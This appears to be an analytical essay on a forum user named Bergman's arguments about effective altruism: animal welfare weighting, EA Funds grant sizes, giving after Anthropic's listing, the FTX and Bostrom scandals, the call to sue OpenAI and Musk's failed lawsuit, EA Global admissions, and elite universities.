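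- If a person's welfare is fixed at 1, the hen's average value is about 0.5, so two hens matter as much as one person.
- If the hen's welfare is fixed at 1, the person's average value is about 500, so it takes 500 hens to match one person.

The two methods start from the same beliefs, but their answers differ by a factor of 250. Shulman thought Rethink had essentially used the first method, which almost guaranteed a high value for small animals. He used elephants and fruit flies as his example. He still thought a corrected version of the case for tiny animals had many strong points. His objection considerably weakens the case for the figure of 1,000, but it doesn't show that people should come first.

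Coefficient Giving will now fund a health programme that saves a year of healthy life for $100, about twice the price it would accept before July 2026. In the analysis Oehlsen mentioned, Saulius Simcikas estimated in 2019 that corporate campaigns affect between 9 and 120 years of chicken life per dollar. At a fifth of that rate, $100 improves between 180 and 2,400 years of chicken life. Bergman would presumably choose the chickens, since JWS's impression was that Bergman thought GiveWell deserved almost no EA money. A donor who chooses the human year disagrees with Bergman's ranking, but his own edit says the ranking wasn't his complaint.

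### Who gets the small grants

On 30 December 2023, Bergman counted EA Funds' grants by size and found it interesting that the Animal Welfare Fund made so few small ones.

| Fund | Grants | Share under $10,000 | Median grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal Welfare Fund | 250 | 3.6% | $50,000 |
| EA Infrastructure Fund | 454 | 35.9% | $15,319 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 429 | 30.8% | $23,544 |

The Animal Welfare Fund had made nine grants of less than $10,000, compared with 163 from the Infrastructure Fund and 132 from the Long-Term Future Fund. Bergman left out the Global Health and Development Fund, which he saw as a different kind of fund because it had made only 20 grants, with a median of $900,000.

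Forum user Charles Dillon was unsurprised. He said the Animal Welfare Fund mostly supports organisations, while the other two funds often pay individuals and small groups for outreach or "upskilling" (learning the skills for a new career). Jason searched the descriptions of the small grants and found 15 mentions of upskilling and 21 of part-time work. He thought a training grant was hard to justify in animal welfare, where good organisations already had projects ready but lacked the money to carry them out.

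Another user, MichaelStJules, said that salaries are lower in animal advocacy than in AI safety, and that many AI safety researchers live in the expensive San Francisco Bay Area. This may well be true, but it makes the pattern harder to explain, because if the same project costs less in animal welfare, the Animal Welfare Fund should have more small grants than the other funds.

Bergman wanted to know why animal welfare should have less use for small projects. He could think of structural reasons, such as an older field having better-developed organisations, but worried he would be inventing them after the fact. He also thought a shortage of money should make all grants smaller or fewer without changing the shape of the distribution.

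Dillon answered that a fund's grants are several distributions added together. For example, a fund that makes 60 training grants of $5,000 and 40 grants of $50,000 to organisations has a median grant of $5,000. If it stops paying for training, the median rises to $50,000, even though no organisation gets more money. Bergman replied, "Yeah you're right, not sure what I missed on the first read".

So the mix of projects can explain the numbers. But the numbers don't show whether that mix is good, because they cover only the grants that the funds made. The Animal Welfare Fund might have received few requests for small grants, or it might have turned down hundreds.

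### Small donors after Anthropic

By 2026 Bergman was suggesting that individuals make small grants themselves, because Anthropic's new billionaires would miss the smallest opportunities. Some people in EA "earn to give", which means they take a highly paid job, such as one at the trading firm Jane Street, and donate much of the salary. Since each extra dollar does somewhat less good than the last, he thought such a job should look "a little less good than it used to", though still pretty good. He thought having a couple of thousand dollars available and watching for one-off opportunities should look a bit better.

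The sums he had in mind are large. In January, Fortune (2026) estimated that Anthropic's seven co-founders were each worth $3.7 billion, so the 80 percent they have promised to give away would have been about $21 billion. Smith cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the Anthropic and OpenAI listings could together create $370 billion in charitable assets. Berger said that spending a tenth of that each year would match the spending of four or five Gates Foundations.

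The money will take time to arrive. Smith reported in September 2026 that both companies planned to list later in the year. *How not to fundraise from Anthropic staff* notes that both had filed the first formal paperwork, and that the average employee can't sell shares until 180 days after a listing. It gives around the second quarter of 2027 as the earliest likely date for employees' money to reach charitable accounts.

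The largest existing funder, Coefficient Giving, already behaves much as Bergman predicts the new ones will. Most of its catastrophic-risk grants above $20 million date from 2026, and it says a shortage of staff time is its main constraint. Its *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) describes a new programme for starting global health funds, which offers a minimum of $200,000. Such a funder is unlikely to investigate a request for $1,000.

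EA Funds argues, by contrast, that a fund spares each donor the work of finding and checking recipients. The time this work takes is worth a larger share of a small gift. If checking an idea takes a day and the donor's day is worth $300, the check costs the equivalent of 30 percent of a $1,000 gift. Bergman's advice therefore works best when donors already know the person and can judge the project quickly. But these donors may end up funding their friends, with nobody else reviewing the decision.

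In *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*, Jeff Kaufman drew a different lesson from the same expected wealth. He thought EA money would probably achieve a lot more in the next few months than in a few years, so he should probably give more that year. He wished he had given more to 80,000 Hours before Open Philanthropy began supporting it, and he didn't want to repeat the mistake. A donor can follow both pieces of advice by making small, unusual grants soon.

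MacAskill also thinks individual giving still matters. In *New interview with Will MacAskill* (2025), he told MHR that even "mega donors" won't solve the world's largest problems, and that individuals can often fund things mega donors can't, though he gave no examples. He thought people were "systematically" not ambitious enough about earning to give. He also wanted animal welfare to become more prominent in EA. He thought it had a smaller public role partly because of a "founder effect", since he and some of the other founders had started out in global health.

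Donors with no promising acquaintance to support can sensibly give to a collection for a fund such as the Animal Welfare Fund, which combines gifts too small to be worth investigating separately into grants that a fund manager can check. MHR recorded the interview for a 2025 Twitter fundraiser for that fund. Bergman had helped to raise money for it the previous winter, along with MHR, Laura Duffy and a user called AbsurdlyMax. On the last day, 3 January 2025, he promised to turn his bedroom into an "EA paradise" with charts, a bed net and a shrine if they raised another $3,000. He told readers to give only if they had no better use for the money.

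## FTX, OpenAI and access to the community

EA's reliance on a few very rich donors caused serious trouble in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had gone into finance to earn to give, with MacAskill's encouragement, and charities across the movement were counting on his grants. Customers had tried to withdraw deposits that FTX no longer had, because Bankman-Fried had been passing their money to his own trading firm. A New York jury convicted him of fraud a year later.

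A second scandal followed in January 2023, when Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher whose work had shaped longtermism, apologised for an email he had sent to a mailing list in the 1990s. He had used a racial slur in the email and written that black people were less intelligent than white people. Bostrom repudiated it, but many people in EA found the apology inadequate, partly because he declined to say whether genes contribute to differences between groups.

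### Evidence and spotlights

Later that month, Bergman posted a quick take prompted by both scandals, *Events as evidence vs. spotlights*, which distinguished two ways an event can affect someone's thinking. It can serve as evidence that changes their model of the world, for instance by making a claim they had doubted seem more likely. It can also act as a spotlight, changing which part of the model they, or a whole community at once, pay attention to.

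In Bergman's example, you and two friends are hiking north on the Appalachian Trail with a map. After an hour you have only a rough idea of where you are. Then you hear traffic and infer that you must be just south of the first road on the map. The noise is evidence, but it is also a spotlight, because it makes all three of you look at the same small part of the map. Your mental pictures of the route are now nearly identical. In the text, the words "the collapse of a financial institution" appear just before "you hear traffic", apparently as a crossed-out joke.

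Bergman hoped to write a longer post connecting the idea to the two scandals, but warned that he often doesn't finish posts. He doesn't seem to have finished this one, as it isn't in his quick takes up to April 2025 or his list of LessWrong posts.

A commenter on *Wrong lessons from the FTX catastrophe* argued that if FTX's collapse was more likely on the critics' view of EA than on EA's own view, people should move towards the critics' view, even when the critics argue in bad faith. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a member thought there was a 20 percent chance that EA's leaders were bad at judging donors. If a collapse like this had a 4 percent chance with bad judges and a 1 percent chance with good ones, the member should now think there is a 50 percent chance that the leaders are bad judges.

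Another member may have known all along that one young man's crypto fortune was paying for a lot of the movement's work. The collapse needn't change that member's estimates much, but it makes the dependence hard to ignore. The member also now knows that everyone else is looking at it, which makes it easier to propose a remedy. The drawback is that a movement preoccupied with crypto donors might overlook weaknesses unrelated to them.

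*Against Learning From Dramatic Events*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues for not reacting at all. Someone who already expected a huge terrorist attack every fifty years should keep spending the same amount on counter-terrorism after one happens. This is sound advice about evidence, but few people have made such an estimate beforehand. For everyone else, the disaster may be the first time they look at the risk. Bergman's distinction helps explain why they react so strongly, but it also gives them an easy excuse afterwards, because they can say they knew about the problem and just hadn't been looking at it.

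### The call to sue OpenAI

In 2017, Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI, then a nonprofit research group, in three equal yearly payments. Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board, where he and another member were responsible for overseeing its safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from the money. It thought OpenAI would probably be extraordinarily important if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, and wanted a close relationship with the organization.

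The same page disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals.

A commenter on *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* said Karnofsky had encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time thinking about safety, but added that one board member's influence is hard to establish. The commenter also rejected the idea that OpenAI might never have existed without the grant.

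On 25 September 2024, Reuters reported that OpenAI planned to turn its core business into a for-profit benefit corporation that the nonprofit's board would no longer control. Bergman, who had recently said he was losing trust in how EA donors applied their principles, now wanted the largest of them to go to court. On 4 October Bergman wrote that he sincerely hoped Open Philanthropy would sue, and called the case for doing so "hugely overdetermined". He gave three reasons:

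- A lawsuit could stop, delay or complicate the restructuring, and make life "appropriately hard" for Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.
- A settlement could bring in a very large sum to spend on doing good.
- Suing would signal that nobody can take advantage of EA funders without a challenge.

He was unsure whether the right plaintiff was Open Philanthropy or Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several EA organisations. Forum user trammell suggested he meant Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. Trammell was probably right, since Good Ventures lists the grant on its website. Another user asked what the legal case would be. Bergman didn't answer in the thread, and his three reasons all concern what a lawsuit might accomplish rather than what law OpenAI had broken.

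Another reader, Chris Leong, suggested negotiating safety conditions as part of a settlement. Ebenezer Dukakis imagined a longer series of events that might delay advanced AI by ten years or more. He cited a report that OpenAI's latest $6.6 billion of investment would become debt at 9 percent interest, or about $600 million a year, if the company failed to convert within two years. OpenAI might then run short of money and stop training new models, and investors might lose faith in AI companies generally. Dukakis admitted that his source might be poor and that Altman could start another company and hire everyone away. Each step is possible, but the ten-year delay depends on all of them happening.

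### Who may sue a charity

American donors usually can't sue a charity for changing direction. Luís Calderón Gómez, a tax law specialist at Cardozo Law School, told Fortune (2024) that they "don't have a lot of recourse", and that bringing such cases normally falls to a state's attorney general. In March of that year, Dana Brakman Reiser of Brooklyn Law School had told Fortune (2024) that generally only other directors or an attorney general can sue. She thought it would be very worrying if every donor to a charity could sue its directors.

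A contract can change this. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it money in its early years, was already suing. Larry Hamermesh, an expert on Delaware corporate law, said in Bloomberg's *Musk Sues OpenAI, Altman for Breaching Founding Mission* that Musk had the right to sue because he was a party to OpenAI's founding agreement. Open Philanthropy would have needed something comparable in its grant agreement. Its public account describes the $30 million as general support and doesn't mention any right to take the money back if OpenAI changed its structure.

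On 14 November 2024, Musk's lawyers filed a new complaint with 26 claims, up from 15, according to Claims Journal's *Musk Escalates Altman Legal Feud, Casting OpenAI as Monopolist* (2024). The claims included breach of charitable trust, which roughly means misusing money given for a charitable purpose. Two days later, Bergman wrote that page 91 of the complaint "mentions this explicitly" and linked to his own earlier call for a lawsuit. He didn't quote the passage, so it isn't clear whether "this" meant the grant or the idea that its donor should sue.

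Jason, who had earlier defended splitting donations, replied with what he called tentative and unresearched thoughts. He asked what Musk could get if he won. The usual remedy for a broken contract is money, and the likely damages looked small next to OpenAI's spending. The same applies to Open Philanthropy's $30 million. Dukakis had put OpenAI's losses at $4–5 billion a year, so repaying the full amount would have equalled two or three days of losses.

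A judge can also order an organisation to do something, such as undo a restructuring. But Jason expected a court to hesitate to harm innocent employees and investors, and to ask whether Musk had waited too long. He thought these obstacles might matter less for an order against Altman personally. He also doubted the fraud claims. Running up credit card bills you never intend to pay is fraud, he said, but deciding later not to pay them is usually only a breach of contract. OpenAI's leaders might likewise have changed their plans after Musk had given most of his money.

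### How it ended

OpenAI completed a different version of its plan in October 2025. Its for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit, but the nonprofit kept the power to appoint those directors. The nonprofit owns about a quarter of the company, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*. The attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated terms, including a continuing role for the nonprofit's safety committee, and let the restructuring go ahead. The outcome was closest to Leong's suggestion of safety conditions, though public officials obtained them and Open Philanthropy never sued.

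Musk's case went to trial in spring 2026. By then he had narrowed it to claims of unjust enrichment and breach of charitable trust, and he wanted the court to restore OpenAI's nonprofit status and remove Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman (Fortune, 2026). After three weeks of testimony, the jury took two hours to reject the claims. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the jurors found he had missed a three-year deadline for suing, and the judge agreed. The jurors did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose.

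Jason had been right to worry about delay, although he was thinking of a judge's discretion to refuse a late request, not a fixed deadline. Musk said he would take the case to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The trial judge had already said there was a "substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

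Open Philanthropy might have had even more trouble with the deadline. Karnofsky was on OpenAI's board in 2019 when it created its for-profit arm, so Open Philanthropy could hardly claim to have just found out. It could have argued that the 2024 plan was a new breach. Musk owns a rival AI company, and OpenAI's lawyer called his suit an attempt to sabotage a competitor. Karnofsky's family connection to Anthropic would have invited the same accusation against Open Philanthropy.

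Bergman's first reason has some support. In its court filing against Musk, OpenAI (2025) complained that his actions had "taken a toll", although a company asking a court for relief has a strong incentive to say so. Bergman's second reason looks weak given the size of the grant. His third is harder to judge, because a funder that sues and loses over a missed deadline may send the opposite signal to the one Bergman wanted.

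### A lower bar for EA Global

Bergman has argued that EA should be easier to get into. Its main conference series, EA Global, admits people by application. On 9 September 2023, Bergman wrote that EA Global and its regional offshoots, EAGx, should lower their bar for admission. He found it "very hard to believe" that admitting the person who had just missed out would do more harm than good.

Daniel Filan replied that the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) pays a few hundred dollars per attendee. He said he would have a fairly high bar for spending that much of his own money to send someone to a conference, though he didn't know what the people just below the bar were like. Bergman later admitted he'd had no good response.

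At EA Global Boston in November 2024, attendees could buy a "cost covering" ticket for what Bergman understood was $1,000. If rejected applicants would pay that much, they would no longer be a burden on CEA. He was now more confident that admitting them would be good, but still less than 80 percent confident.

In a footnote he suggested that CEA might make money. The average cost is the total cost divided by the number of attendees, and the marginal cost is what one more attendee adds to the total. Suppose a conference spends $1,050,000 on its venue and staff, plus $300 per person on food and materials. With 1,500 attendees the total is $1.5 million, or $1,000 each. But the next attendee adds only $300, so a $1,000 ticket leaves CEA with $700 more. Filan's few hundred dollars and Bergman's $1,000 could both be right if Filan meant the marginal cost and the ticket covers the average. Once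 the hall is full, the marginal cost may be higher because another attendee may require a bigger hall.

Bergman also argued that many people who agree with EA, and may already give away 10 percent of their income, need a way in before they try anything more ambitious. Some find one in a university group, and others could find one at a conference. If the conference selects applicants for achievements and connections that they would only acquire after becoming involved, people who need a way in never get started. He had in mind one rejected applicant who had gone to a non-elite university, had an ordinary middle-class career and gave 10 percent, mostly to global health. Bergman acknowledged that this was a single case and that CEA's staff knew more than he did, and said he had never been rejected himself.

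Forum user harfe asked whether this person had tried an EAGx event, which has lower standards and can serve as the way in. Bergman had included EAGx in his 2023 complaint, but the Boston post was about EA Global, and harfe's question makes that post's argument much weaker. NickLaing agreed with Bergman, but thought anyone who gives 10 percent has already cleared a "medium bar". Jason suggested admitting each such person only once, since a first conference should help them most and a limit would reduce the risk of diluting the event. He also worried that letting people pay extra to get in might be unfair.

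The Forum now displays a notice under the Boston post that its author no longer endorses it, so it would be wrong to quote the post as Bergman's current view. He gave no reason in the thread, so the notice doesn't show that he now likes the bar where it is.

Bergman had imagined something like a 25 percent increase, but *Open EA Global* proposed abolishing admissions altogether, noting that the last conference had 1,500 attendees while NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, had 13,000. A commenter on *EA Global admissions bar* thought that, at worst, having no bar would attract a new group of applicants much less suitable than the current ones. But a reader of *How CEA approaches applications to our programs* warned that rejected applicants may sour on EA and tell others about it.

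CEA has kept its application process but moved some way towards Bergman's position. In its plans for 2025 and beyond, it aimed to raise attendance while keeping attendees satisfied and continuing to select them. It asked people not to stay away over the cost of their attendance, because it considered the subsidy a good use of money. That answers Filan's objection for the people CEA most wants, but doesn't settle it for those who narrowly miss selection. hbesceli (2026), in *My disagreements with CEA's approach to stewarding EA*, argued that before pursuing growth, CEA should ask whether the movement still embodies its own principles, and feared it had become more ideological and less interested in the truth.

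### Elite universities and inner circles

If university groups are one of the main ways into the community, it matters which universities have them. In August 2022, after several Ivy League schools had rejected him, Bergman wrote *Most Ivy-smart students aren't at Ivy-tier schools*. He used admissions records from his high school to see how students with very high grades and test scores had fared when they applied to Harvard, Princeton, Yale, MIT and Stanford.

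Bergman calculated that 57.6 percent of these students would get into at least one of the five universities if they applied to all of them and the five decisions were independent. For example, an applicant with a 16 percent chance at each university would have a 42 percent chance of five rejections, and so a 58 percent chance of at least one offer. But the universities look for similar things in applicants, so the real chance is lower. If they all wanted exactly the same students, applying to five would be no better than applying only to the one most likely to admit them, which was Yale at 24 percent. Bergman guessed that the true figure was about 35 percent.

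He also found that the 75th-percentile SAT score at the University of Maryland, then ranked 59th in the country, was about the same as the 25th-percentile score at Harvard. With round figures of 30,000 undergraduates at Maryland and 7,000 at Harvard, about a quarter of Maryland's students, or 7,500, would be above that score, compared with three quarters of Harvard's, or 5,250.

The argument's weak point is the SAT, which one commenter noted can't separate the very best students from the merely excellent, because about 4,500 a year score 1570 or more out of 1600. Another reader knew about 40 people who had reached Olympiad training camps or research finals, and nearly all had gone to top-ten universities. Bergman's records also came from a single upper-middle-class school. The claim in his title is probably true if "Ivy-smart" means having the scores of a typical Ivy League student, but may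 well be false if it means being among the best in the country at something.

Bergman called it a "non-crazy takeaway" that EA should care less about where people studied, though he didn't argue for it. A Forum reader of *Most Ivy-smart students aren't at Ivy-tier schools* said that if many able people are elsewhere, EA should do more outreach online and through conferences that choose their own attendees. This works only if those conferences don't favor applicants who were in an elite university's EA group.

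In a 2026 Forum comment, Bergman objected to a claim that EA has no secret inner circle. He said he had seen several layers of such circles, largely through university groups, and thought it was bad to mislead people about this. His example was access to the offices of Constellation, a centre in Berkeley where many AI safety researchers work. He took no position on whether such circles were good overall, though he said this one certainly had benefits.

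Bergman is a credible witness because he founded a university group and received an EA grant. But admitting only some people to an office isn't very secretive, and most workplaces do the same. His example would be stronger if he had shown that people inside hear about jobs and grants that outsiders never do.

On 9 March 2024, Bergman proposed reaching students with no connection to EA by setting up a table on university campuses with laptops running the paid version of Claude. Students and professors could give it a hard question from a problem set while onlookers watched on a big monitor. He called the idea "sorta gimmicky", but thought most students who used AI were still on the free ChatGPT-3.5 and didn't know how much better the best models had become.

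Bella, another Forum user, had a "vague fear" that the main effect would be to build hype about AI. Neither of them had evidence about how students would react, but the design gives some reason for her fear. A student who watches a model solve a difficult problem may start to worry about where the technology is going, or may buy a subscription. To make the first reaction more likely, the people at the table would also have to show some of the model's failures and discuss the risks.
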